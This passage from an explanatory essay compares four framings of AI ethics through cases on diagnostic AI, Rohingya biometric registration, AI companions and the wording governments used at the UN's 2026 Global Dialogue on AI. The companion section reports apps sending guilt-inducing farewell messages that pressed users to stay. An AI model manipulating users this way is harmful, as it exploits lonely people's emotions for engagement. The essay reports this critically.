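The letter opposes a comprehensive treaty and a single global regulator. It favours several overlapping initiatives. The UN's scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance would build agreement on a basic set of issues, and the next AI summit, in Geneva, would hold governments and companies to their promises. The slow progress of the Framework Convention gives this preference some support, since even with wide exemptions the treaty had attracted one ratification in two years. But a claimant wrongly flagged by software needs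 one body that can order a correction, and overlapping initiatives could leave her unsure where to go.

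## Where the four framings give different advice

The choice between the four framings matters when a system does something valuable at the expense of something else. Software that recommends the wrong cancer treatment is unacceptable under all four. The table shows how each framing's supporters typically answer the five questions from the first section.

| | Human-centred AI | Beneficial AI | AI for good | Human rights by design |
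|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whose interests count?** | Users, and in policy texts also workers, citizens and society | Everyone, including future generations | People with a recognised problem, such as hunger | Everyone whose rights the system may affect, including non-users |
| **Which value comes first?** | Agency | Welfare | Welfare, especially of people in need | Rights |
| **What may not be traded away?** | People's ability to understand, overrule and stop the system | In principle nothing, though many supporters make an exception for human survival or control of the future | Nothing that the phrase itself specifies | A few absolute rights. Limits on other rights must pass a proportionality test |
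| **Who decides?** | Designers with users, or whoever oversees the system | AI developers and the governments that regulate them | Funders, charities, companies and UN agencies | Legislators, regulators and courts |
| **What counts as failure?** | People cannot control the system, or lose skills they need | People are worse off overall | The problem is no smaller, or the money would have done more elsewhere | The system violates someone's rights, even if most people gain |

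Some authors answer differently. London and Heidari, for example, include a protected minimum for each person in their account of benefit, and Floridi and colleagues include consent among their factors for AI for good.

When two people disagree about a system, it helps to ask whether agreeing on all the facts would end the argument. If it would, the dispute is about facts. If it wouldn't, but one design could satisfy both people, they differ only in emphasis. If no design could satisfy both, their values conflict.

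### A diagnosis from a machine

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic AI system. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

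An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), explains how the hard cases worked. The physician or AI system starts with a few sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils, then asks questions, orders tests and commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked. If the file lacks a test result, this model invents a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Another model marks the diagnosis out of five, and a four counts as correct because the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

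The physicians worked alone, without specialist colleagues, and the simulations could not show whether patients would recover. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital in which patients will use MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

If the hospital results are just as good, should a physician still have the final say? *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) gives some idea of the drawbacks. With AI help, the accuracy of 46 physicians rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. But physicians accepted the AI's correction only 64.3 percent of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer 64.6 percent of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong.

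A rough calculation for the emergency cases uses these rates, with the AI right about 80 of 100 patients and the physician about 47, and assumes that their mistakes are unrelated.

- Both are right about 38 patients.
- Only the AI is right about 42. The physician accepts its correction for 27 of them.
- Only the physician is right about 9, and sticks to the correct diagnosis for 6 of them.
- Both are wrong about the other 11.

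Together they diagnose 71 patients correctly, compared with 47 for the physician alone and 80 for the AI alone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that whether a second reader helps depends on whether the physician and the AI err on different cases. Here, even if the physician were right about all 20 patients whom the AI got wrong, the total would rise only to 74, still below the AI's 80, because the physician would still reject too many good corrections.

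The rates come from a different set of questions, and physicians who knew how accurate the AI was might defer to it more often. But the calculation fits the earlier research on human-AI teams and a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that *AI Consilium* (2026) describes. In that trial, AI improved the physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone. Physicians are also an unreliable safeguard against faulty software. In another study that *AI Consilium* describes, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

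Someone who judges AI by its outcomes would therefore take the final say away from physicians if the hospital study confirmed these results, but would first check for side effects, such as physicians losing the skill to notice when the system fails. A supporter of AI for good would ask where the hospital or charity plans to use the system. A village clinic without a physician has nobody to overrule MAI-DxO, so its choice may be between the system and no diagnosis.

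A human rights lawyer would ask whether the system is as accurate for minorities as for everyone else, whether patients know that software diagnosed them, and who compensates them for mistakes. EU data protection law also restricts purely automated decisions that seriously affect people, with exceptions such as explicit consent.

Supporters of human-centred AI have the strongest reason to keep the physician in charge. But the patient has more at stake than the physician, and her control over her own body does not depend on the physician's power to change a diagnosis. She can hear the AI's diagnosis and the physician's doubts, and then decide whether to have the operation.

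Most of this dispute is about facts. For now, physicians should keep the final say, because a score in a simulation is not enough reason to remove it. If giving them the final say also lowers accuracy in real hospitals, the case for it is weak, because a patient with a missed cancer gains little from knowing that a human missed it. Without the final say, physicians could still stop a malfunctioning system, order another test or refer a disagreement to a colleague. People who, like Mike Cooley, value skilled work for its own sake would still face a conflict of values, because preserving that work would mean accepting some wrong diagnoses.

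### Fingerprints for food

About 1.19 million Rohingya refugees from Myanmar were living in camps in Bangladesh in March 2026, according to UNHCR, the UN refugee agency. In 2018 UNHCR and the Bangladeshi government began jointly registering the refugees, using fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Those who registered received a "Smart Card", which they needed for food and other aid. Software that matches a new scan to a stored one makes it hard for anyone to collect rations under two names.

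Human Rights Watch's *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) draws on interviews with 24 refugees. All but one said staff had not mentioned sharing their data with Myanmar, the country they had fled. UNHCR gave refugees a receipt that recorded whether they agreed to the sharing, but it was in English, which only three of the 24 could read. One of the three found that staff had ticked "yes" without asking him. Between 2018 and 2021 Bangladesh sent Myanmar at least 830,000 names, along with biometric data, so that Myanmar could assess who was eligible to return. UNHCR's policy requires an impact assessment before such transfers. The agency said it had done several risk assessments but not a full impact assessment.

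UNHCR denied wrongdoing. It said that staff had asked for consent, that refugees could get the card without agreeing to the sharing, and that it had found no resulting harm. Twenty-four interviews cannot show how often staff failed to ask, especially since Myanmar had already cleared 21 of the 24 for return. But separate research in Forced Migration Review also describes how staff registered many refugees without their informed consent.

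In 2025 the dispute spread to families who had been in the camps since the early 1990s. The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025) reports that 300 to 400 families lost food aid and cooking fuel after refusing to give fingerprints and iris scans. UNHCR replied that biometrics prevent fraud and help keep donors' confidence. The campaign group Privacy International objected that consent is not free when refusal could mean losing life-saving help.

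UNHCR has kept the condition. Its *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities* tells refugees that refusing to let the agency process their data may end their registration and aid. It also lists seven government bodies that will have access to the data, including the Election Commission, and says Bangladesh has promised not to pass more data to Myanmar.

| | Would accept | Would reject | Would ask first |
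|---|---|---|---|
| **Supporters of AI for good** | Registration that gets food to hungry people | An expensive system that feeds nobody extra | Does it work better than a card with a photograph? |
| **Supporters of beneficial AI** | Whichever scheme leaves people best off overall | A scheme whose dangers outweigh the food it saves | How much fraud does it stop, and how likely is misuse of the data? |
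| **Supporters of human rights by design** | Biometrics that are necessary, with strong safeguards | Cutting off people who refuse, or sending data to Myanmar without consent | Would less data be enough? |
| **Supporters of human-centred AI** | Registration that refugees understand and can correct | Receipts that refugees cannot read | What are refugees afraid of, and who helps when a scan fails? |

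On the receipts, the four groups differ only in emphasis. All four have a reason to want staff to explain the form aloud in Rohingya, and nobody would lose food as a result.

Refugees could have been fed without Bangladesh sending their data to Myanmar. UNHCR's best defence is that refugees have a right to return and that most lack documents proving where they come from. Human Rights Watch recommends keeping data for returns separate from data for aid, which would respect that right without making anyone fear losing their rations. The matter is still pressing because, as CNA reported, Myanmar said in August 2026 that it had verified more than 300,000 refugees for return.

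UNHCR's argument about donors is a factual claim. If biometrics keep donors paying, they are very valuable. According to Michigan Public's *Food assistance slashed for hundreds of thousands of Rohingya refugees* (2026), the World Food Programme had to cut rations to $8 a month in 2023 because donations fell, and programmes for the Rohingya were only about half funded in 2025. Both shortfalls came after the mass registration, so registration did not prevent them, though they might have been worse without it.

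Families who refuse biometric checks are a harder case. Suppose the checks stop 3 percent of rations from going to people who are not entitled to them. With 1.19 million refugees, that is about 36,000 rations a month. If 400 families of five refuse the scan, feeding them anyway puts at most 2,000 rations at risk. Someone who cares only about outcomes should therefore feed them too, unless so many others would then refuse that the checks became useless. In that case, cutting off 2,000 people might protect the food of everyone else. Human rights lawyers would still object to using hunger to obtain a fingerprint, even if they agreed on the facts, because the conflict is over values.

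### A companion that its users like

An AI companion is a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. It can make people less lonely, at least for a while. De Freitas and colleagues (2025) found in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* that talking to an AI companion helped about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching videos.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who chose to use it more tended to be lonelier at the end, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable. This does not prove that the chatbot caused these differences, because people who were becoming lonelier may have turned to it more.

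Some companies also make their apps hard to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. More than a third of the time, the app answered with a message that pressed the user to stay, for instance by making them feel guilty. In experiments, such messages increased people's activity after they had said goodbye by up to 14 times, and people stayed out of curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment.

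Suppose a widower called Colin talks to his AI companion for three hours every evening. He likes it, and he has stopped going to his choir.

A charity that works on loneliness might well count the companion as AI for good, but should compare it with paying for Colin's taxi to choir practice. Someone interested in his overall welfare would ask how he is likely to be doing in two years, and how he would spend his evenings without it. The companion may be worse for him than the choir but better than watching television alone.

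Human rights law protects the privacy of Colin's conversations and his freedom to spend his evenings as he likes. It gives the authorities little reason to interfere if he chooses to let his friendships slowly lapse. The EU's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that are likely to cause significant harm, but a single message that makes Colin feel guilty probably falls short of that.

Supporters of human-centred AI would disagree among themselves about chatbots used for company. A usability tester would find that the user is satisfied and achieves his goals. Olivia Guest classes these chatbots as harmful displacement, because people may lose an ability they used to exercise with one another.

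The guilt-inducing farewells are an easy case, since the company gains from them and Colin does not. Whether the companion is causing his isolation is a question of fact. If researchers showed that it was, and Colin read the evidence and still wanted to keep using it, his welfare and his agency would conflict. An adult should be allowed to make that choice, though the case for stepping in is much stronger with a 12-year-old.

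The app could reduce the conflict by asking Colin in advance whether he wants a time limit or a reminder on choir nights, so that he decides before he is tired and lonely. Closer supervision would give him less privacy. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes Therabot, a chatbot whose operators monitor every reply and contact patients when something goes wrong. That is reasonable for a patient who has agreed to treatment, but Colin may not want a company's staff to read what he says about his late wife.

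### Can the framings work in layers?

These cases suggest a way to combine the framings instead of choosing between them.

1. Human rights set the limits, which rule out some designs whatever their advantages.
2. Benefit sets the aim, so developers choose the remaining design that does the most good. AI for good applies this aim to particular social problems.
3. Human-centred design supplies the method for making that design work for the people who use it.

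This ordering handles much of the refugee case well. Respect for rights rules out sending data to Myanmar without consent. Among the remaining schemes, the aim of feeding people favours the one that loses the least food. Working with refugees then leads to better explanations and help when a scan fails. The ordering also works for Colin's app, since there are plenty of ways to make a good companion without the manipulative farewells.

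Human rights by design works less well when respecting a right leads to deaths. Suppose a hospital can train diagnostic software on all its old patient records, or only on the records of patients who agree. Asking for consent would leave gaps in the data, so the software would miss 40 more cancers a year. If privacy is a strict limit, the hospital must still ask for consent, and would have to even if the software missed 4,000 more.

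Few human rights lawyers would go that far. A court applying the proportionality test might let the hospital use all the records if it removed names, kept the data secure and allowed patients to opt out. That seems the right answer, but the court can reach it only by comparing the loss of privacy with the lives saved, so the benefit helps to determine the limit that was supposed to constrain it. Only the few absolute rights always take priority over benefit.

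Rights can also conflict. If donors really refused to pay until every refugee had given a fingerprint, respecting one family's right to privacy could leave another family without the food it has a right to. Putting rights first does not settle which family should give way. Judging by total benefit would bring back the aggregation problem, because the family that refuses might lose simply because it is outnumbered.

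The ordering is also weak because it treats human control only as a method. Cooley could fairly object that this assumes he is wrong without arguing for it. In Colin's case, agency is an aim that competes with welfare, so it cannot be only a means to welfare.

Designers also have to talk to the people affected before they can know which rights are at risk, so consultation cannot wait until the end. Rohingya refugees protested in November 2018, partly because they feared that officials would use their data to force them back to Myanmar. A team that settled the legal limits and the aims before speaking to the refugees might have missed the danger that mattered most to them.

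The ordering is easier to defend as a presumption. Rights would normally come first, and anyone seeking an exception would have to show that lives or other rights depended on it and that no less intrusive design would protect them. The hospital might be able to show this, but Bangladesh could not have done so for the 830,000 names it sent to Myanmar, because no one's food depended on sending them.

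## Which framing governments choose in international talks

Diplomats choose among the four framings when they draft a speech or declaration on AI. Their choices are easiest to compare at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, because governments from every region spoke there on the same subject. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended.

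UN Secretary-General António Guterres used several framings in one speech, according to the UN's *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day. He called human rights non-negotiable, insisted that people must make the final decisions in justice, healthcare and policing, and hoped that AI could become "the great equalizer of the 21st century". The ministers who followed had only a few minutes each, so they had to be more selective.

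### Who mentioned human rights in Geneva

In *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), published on EJIL: Talk!, Yohannes Ayalew and two other legal scholars compared the written statements. They found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement of the Group of 77 and China (G77), a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay tied human-centric AI to international human rights law. They concluded that governments disagree on whether a global approach based on human rights is needed.

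The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) uses none of the three terms, although it does refer to "people-centred" AI, human oversight, safeguards against discrimination and respect for international law. The G77 called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". The EU's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes the EU's approach as "both human-centric and grounded in international human rights law", and connects it with the AI rules the EU has already adopted.

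The table adds other speakers, using the first day's transcript and that of the second, UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*.

| Speaker | Mentioned human rights? | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| G77 and China | No | Development, financing and skills |
| China | No | "AI for good" and every country's equal right to develop AI |
| United States | No | Liberty, voluntary cooperation and the spread of American AI |
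| Britain | No | Partnerships with developing countries |
| EU | Yes | Trust, safety and competitiveness |
| India | Yes | Human oversight and a voice for poorer countries |
| Indonesia | Yes | Help for poorer countries before new duties |
| Qatar | Yes | Shared models, including in Arabic |

Ireland came closest to human rights by design, asking for an approach based on human rights "from the design stage onwards".

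A word count like this is a crude measure. The organisers cut off speakers who ran over time, including the American representative, so a minister may have planned to mention rights but run out of time. The count also misses synonyms. The American representative spoke of liberty and preventing censorship, which are matters of rights even though she did not use the term.

### What the Group of 77's silence means

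Only eight weeks earlier, at a preparatory meeting in New York on 13 May, the G77 had ended its statement by committing itself to AI that "respects human rights". In July it also praised the General Assembly's first resolutions on AI, from 2024. In one of these, which the Assembly adopted without a vote, governments called on one another not to use AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law.

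Members of the group, including India, Indonesia, Qatar, Botswana, Guatemala and Mozambique, also mentioned rights when they spoke for themselves in Geneva. Uruguay is the clearest case. Its delegation read out the G77 statement, which does not mention human rights, but Uruguay's own statement grounded AI in human rights law. More than 130 governments have to accept a group statement, and the July text alone does not show whether rights are missing because a few of them objected, because the drafters ran out of room, or because everyone expected members to raise the topic separately.

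The May statement suggests some caution. Human rights were on the meeting's agenda, so the group had to address them, and it said that countries must develop and use AI "in line with international law". That phrase covers human rights treaties, but also the rule that states should stay out of one another's internal affairs. A government that wants the police to obey human rights law and a government that dislikes criticism of its police can therefore both support it, for different reasons.

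Human rights were also one of the Dialogue's four official themes and had their own UN session. In a summary the UN published afterwards, the two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, listed respect for human rights as one of four areas of "emerging convergence". The summary is limited evidence of agreement between governments, because the co-chairs wrote it themselves and no government had to sign it.

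### Why access became the shared theme

Ayalew and colleagues identify access to AI technology as the only recurring theme that could produce real commitments. It clearly appeals to poorer countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a world in which the United States and China have most of the advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability, and other countries depend on technology they neither develop nor fully control. Uganda's minister told the Dialogue that Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's computing power for AI. Costa Rica's minister said that Latin America and the Caribbean, with more than 660 million people, had attracted 1 percent of global AI investment.

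The South Centre, a think tank set up by developing countries, warned in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that these countries may come to depend on foreign AI systems, including some trained on their own national data.

Rich and powerful governments can support access too. China can offer its free open models, such as DeepSeek. The United States wants partner countries to adopt what it calls the full American AI stack, from chips to applications. The EU can present access as a contribution to the Sustainable Development Goals. Supporting access doesn't require any of them to accept a new limit on how it treats its own citizens, which is probably the main reason access is easier to agree on than rights.

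The United States, China and the G77 mean different things by sovereignty. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, American officials urged countries to build "real AI sovereignty" on American technology, according to New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026). China's ambassador in Geneva defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides”*, 2026). The G77 wants more than a choice of suppliers, and asked for money, technology and training so that its members can develop, adapt and govern AI themselves.

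A speaker from the Children's Investment Fund Foundation explained the difference with the example of a health ministry in a poor country that runs a diagnostic model with a donor's money. If a foreign company owns the model and hosts it abroad, the ministry may lose it when the grant ends. The ministry would then have had access for a few years without gaining the ability to run the service.

In April the G77 also asked for the Dialogue to cover how "unilateral coercive measures", a term that usually means economic sanctions, affect developing countries' ability to benefit from AI. Talk of access tends to hide this grievance, because a government can promise to share AI widely while still deciding which countries may buy its chips.

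The cost of compliance also helps explain why some governments are wary of rights-based rules. Indonesia's minister called human rights central to AI governance, but ended with the principle "capacity before compliance". Malawi's minister complained that his country lacks scale yet must meet the same high standards as others. They have a point, because a labour ministry without technical staff cannot test whether imported hiring software discriminates.

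However, the principle is a poor excuse for a government's own conduct. The Dutch court stopped SyRI mainly because of its secrecy, and a government does not need advanced chips to avoid secrecy.

### Chinese and American wording

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for a "people-centered" approach that increases human well-being and respects the rights and interests of humanity. China's industry minister said in Geneva that this initiative and the 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan were both meant to ensure "AI for good". The minister's use of the phrase is broader than the ITU summits' and closer to beneficial AI, because it includes ethics reviews and a balance between development and safety.

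The main difference between "people-centred" and the EU's similar-sounding "human-centric" is who has the rights. The EU statement refers to the rights and freedoms of individuals, who can take their own governments to court. The Chinese minister claimed an equal right to develop and benefit from AI for all countries, whatever their "size, strength, or social system".

The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China founded with Zambia, made the same claim in Geneva. It also wanted AI suppliers to obey the law of every country where people use their products, particularly on data and information security. This would protect people from foreign companies if their country has strong privacy law, but it would also require those companies to keep their chatbots off any topics that a government with strict censorship bans.

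The American government uses a different vocabulary. President Trump's order of January 2025 made it policy to keep the United States dominant in AI in order to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". The AI Action Plan that followed in July is called *Winning the Race*. Human flourishing is a welfare aim, while a race belongs to the economic frame that Ulnicane found in earlier AI policy. The two are compatible only if an American victory makes people's lives better, and the order rests on the assumption that it would.

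The Action Plan also opposed letting international bodies create AI governance frameworks, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The American representative in Geneva took the same position, calling voluntary cooperation between government and industry the only approach to AI security flexible enough to meet new challenges without stifling innovation.

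### Paris, New Delhi and Bridgetown

Governments risk little by making speeches, so a refusal to sign a shared text might be more informative. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its title referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI for people and the planet, and its text called for AI that is both human-centric and based on human rights. The United States and Britain did not sign.

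Neither government said it objected to human rights. The British government complained that the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal enough with the harder questions of national security. The American reasons have to be inferred mainly from Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, in which he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Five months earlier, both governments had signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which makes far stronger demands on human rights. The Paris signatures alone are therefore a poor guide to a government's commitment to human rights, since they would rank China, which signed, above Britain, which did not.

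At the New Delhi summit a year later, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said "We totally reject global governance of AI", as Daily Tribune's *U.S. ‘totally’ rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported. Yet the United States then endorsed the summit's declaration, along with China and more than 80 other governments and organisations. This was less inconsistent than it looks, because the declaration gave no international body any power over American companies. The Indian hosts had built it around wide access and voluntary cooperation.

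India's account of the summit was different. In Geneva, its minister said the summit had reflected the principles of human oversight, human rights and the prevention of misuse. The declaration was broad enough for governments to leave with different ideas of what they had agreed. India could describe the summit as a success for human rights, while the United States could describe it as a success for its own technology.

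Barbados and the UN called another summit, on AI safety, for 23 November 2026 in Bridgetown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) sets out the plans. The main topic was a proposal by Guterres for a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His envoy Amandeep Gill reassured governments beforehand that "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation". The organisers planned no negotiated text but expected pledges. They also expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend.

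The subject was closer to beneficial AI than to the other framings, but the organisers gave one of the roundtables to access, inclusion and linguistic diversity. Gill linked the two topics by pointing out that many countries cannot test models made elsewhere or prepare for an attack. He said that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. For a small state, access therefore includes the means to protect itself from AI as well as to use it.

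### What the wording reveals

On one reading, a government's choice of phrase shows what it will accept. Officials spend weeks on these texts, which suggests that the wording matters. Once a government has signed a phrase, campaigners and other governments can quote it back. Governments' choices are also fairly consistent. The EU asked for a human-centric approach grounded in universal human rights during the preparatory talks and again in Geneva. The United States alone pushed back when the UN launched the Dialogue in September 2025, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, and it rejected global governance again in New Delhi.

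On the other reading, governments use these phrases out of courtesy, and the wording has little bearing on their conduct. Governments with very different records have all accepted human rights language in non-binding texts, as they did in the General Assembly in 2024. The host government chooses a theme, and the others repeat it to be polite. If so, counting how often governments use each phrase tells us little about what they will do.

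Law and practice in three countries support parts of both.

**Britain** did not mention human rights in its Geneva speech, but its Human Rights Act lets people enforce the European Convention in British courts. The Act gave a man in Cardiff a remedy that wording in a speech could not. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled in his case that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because officers had too much discretion over whom to look for and where. The judges did not ban the technology, and British police have since used it more.

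**India** did mention human rights. Its Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right in 2017, so the commitment has some legal basis. But its 2023 data protection law lets the central government exempt its own agencies on grounds such as security and public order. These are the agencies most likely to use AI for surveillance. India's AI governance guidelines are also mostly voluntary, in keeping with the minister's promise of growth "without stifling innovation".

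**China** protects people from companies more than its critics sometimes acknowledge. Under its 2021 personal information law, people can demand an explanation of an automated decision that greatly affects them and can refuse to have it made by software alone. Companies may not use such software to charge some customers unreasonably more than others. The phrase "people-centred" fits these rules well.

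It fits much less well where the state's power is at stake. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that threatens state power. Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that police in Xinjiang used a data system that flagged people for investigation over lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity. China signed a text in Paris calling for AI based on human rights, but its signature was a poor guide to how Chinese police use such systems.

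The courtesy reading is right about the broad phrases. Nobody could have told from a minister's mention or omission of human rights in July that a British claimant could take the police to court, or that Indian agencies could be exempt from privacy law. The first reading does better with specific demands. China's insistence on national sovereignty and on the supplier's duty to obey local law closely matches its censorship rules. The EU's reference to human rights law matches duties in the AI Act, some of which it has postponed. American resistance to global rules matches the administration's preference for voluntary cooperation.

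Signing a treaty is better evidence of a government's position than a speech, because a government that later ratifies the treaty takes on legal duties. Japan and Uruguay have both signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, although Japan did not mention human rights in Geneva. But a signature can become outdated. The United States signed in September 2024 under President Biden and is still listed as a signatory, although President Trump's officials now reject global governance of AI.

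## The objection that the phrases are too vague

Governments with very different laws all signed the Paris statement on human-centric AI. Critics suspect they could agree so easily because the phrase does not commit them to anything.

1. Human-centred AI, beneficial AI, AI for good and human rights by design have no agreed meaning.
2. A phrase without an agreed meaning rules nothing out.
3. A phrase that rules nothing out cannot guide anyone or hold anyone to account.
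4. So none of the four phrases can guide anyone or hold anyone to account.

This would be a more basic fault than giving bad advice, since a phrase has to recommend something before anyone can disagree with it.

### How principles documents define their terms

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena provided the best-known evidence that the meanings differ when they surveyed 84 principles documents from companies, governments, universities and campaign groups in 2019. They found promises to promote good in 41 of the documents. Their category included well-being, the common good and social good, so it covers the language of both beneficial AI and AI for good. Few of the documents defined what "good" meant, and the definitions were as different as peace and happiness, economic prosperity and the augmentation of human senses.

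The writers also disagreed about who should benefit. Companies tended to name their customers, while others named society, humanity, the planet or "all sentient creatures". The AI in the poultry shed is beneficial if only customers count, but probably not if hens do. One suggestion was to treat customer demand as proof that AI does good, but customers also demand harmful products such as cigarettes.

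*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) is a larger survey of 200 documents from 37 countries. It calls "human-centeredness" a "catch-all" category, because many writers defined it as a collection of things that humans value, such as freedom and privacy. IBM's guide for designers recommends aligning AI with the norms and values of the user group. If the users are landlords who screen tenants, this may not protect the tenants. The complaint by Sigfrids and colleagues that nobody has defined "human-centric" therefore applies well beyond the EU.

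Rights language was less vague on one point, discrimination. The Toronto Declaration set out at length what the term means in international law, whereas most other texts only mentioned it.

Almost two thirds of the documents that Corrêa and colleagues studied date from 2017 to 2019, before the EU wrote its AI Act, and 98 percent have no legal force. Researchers also have to group similar terms before counting them, which can make agreement look wider than it is. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) lists one review that condensed 47 principles from six documents into five. If anything, the surveys understate how much the meanings differ.

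### What a vague phrase can rule out

A phrase without an agreed meaning can still rule some things out. "Tall" has no exact boundary, but a man of 1.5 metres is clearly not tall. Similarly, nobody could seriously call software that helps terrorists make nerve gas "AI for good", though people don't need a slogan to reject such software. The objection makes more sense as a claim about hard cases, where reasonable people disagree and want guidance.

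Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that commitments to make AI "fair" or to respect "human dignity" are "not specific enough to be action-guiding".

Two care services could sincerely promise to respect their clients' dignity and still disagree about putting cameras in the bathroom. One might keep them out because being filmed undressed is humiliating, while the other might install them because it is humiliating to lie on the floor until a neighbour calls. The promise does not help their engineers choose. Mittelstadt adds that developers need a separate justification at each stage between a principle and a technical requirement, so agreement on the principle does not settle the later stages. *AI Ethics* (2022) cites a study, based on interviews with 21 practitioners, which concluded that the existing principles were too broad to give tangible guidance.

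Mittelstadt also compares AI with medicine, and this comparison counts against the idea that vague wording is the main problem. Medical ethics relies on four principles, usually given as respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and justice. They are about as broad as "human-centred AI", yet they have shaped medical training, policy and ethics codes. Mittelstadt credits this to advantages that AI developers lacked:

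- Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to the patient. Developers in companies answer mainly to shareholders.
- Medicine has a long professional history, in which scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study led to more specific rules.
- Hospitals have tested ways of turning principles into practice, including ethics committees that assess difficult cases.
- A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise.

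A vague principle can therefore guide people if someone has the authority to decide what it requires. Mittelstadt accepted that regulation with clear duties could make principles succeed in AI too. The AI Act will impose some such duties once its rules for high-risk systems apply, but it does not require developers to hold a professional licence.

### Whether reading a code of ethics changes decisions

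The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, intends its code of ethics to be a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether it serves that purpose in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and received a short version of the code and a link to the full text.

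Everyone then considered 11 short vignettes describing dilemmas about matters such as collecting user data and being honest with customers. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one vignette, they could download data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home, or stay longer at the office. Among the students, 27 of the 29 with the code and 32 of the 34 without it chose to stay. The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or professionals.

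McNamara and colleagues reported only that they had found no evidence of an effect, and acknowledged that more participants might reveal one. Thilo Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) goes too far in taking the experiment to mean that codes have almost no effect. On a vignette about intellectual property, 71 percent of the professionals with the code chose the first action, compared with 50 percent of those without it. A gap this large can easily arise by chance in at least one of the 11 vignettes, but it could also reflect a real effect.

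The control group had also just read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured only what the code added to that reminder. The participants reported what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

News stories may have more influence than codes of ethics. One vignette resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced diesel cars' emissions only when it detected an inspection. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would write such software, and the other students were more willing. The 19 may already have cared more about ethics, but perhaps a concrete case guides people better than a general rule.

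Even if the ACM code has no effect, vagueness may not be the reason. Mittelstadt considers the code short and theoretical, but it is far more specific than a phrase like "beneficial AI". He also cites a meta-analysis which found that codes change conduct only when organisations build them into their culture and enforce them.

Working conditions matter too, and a clearer code does not give developers more time or power. In *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), 14 of 22 developers who prioritised deadlines reported that this interfered with ethical considerations. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) describes research by Widder and colleagues in which engineers noticed ethical problems but often lacked the power to deal with them.

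A procedure may influence developers more than a text does. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019), in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice*, had developers use RESOLVEDD, a decision-making method from business ethics. The developers showed more responsibility, even though they had no motivation of their own to use the method.

AI agents now write a lot of software, so codes of ethics may soon matter more for them than for human programmers. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examines the files in which developers give coding agents their standing instructions. The ethical statements in these files are narrower than published principles and focus on developers rather than users or society. The paper suggests building benchmarks to test whether such statements change what the agents do.

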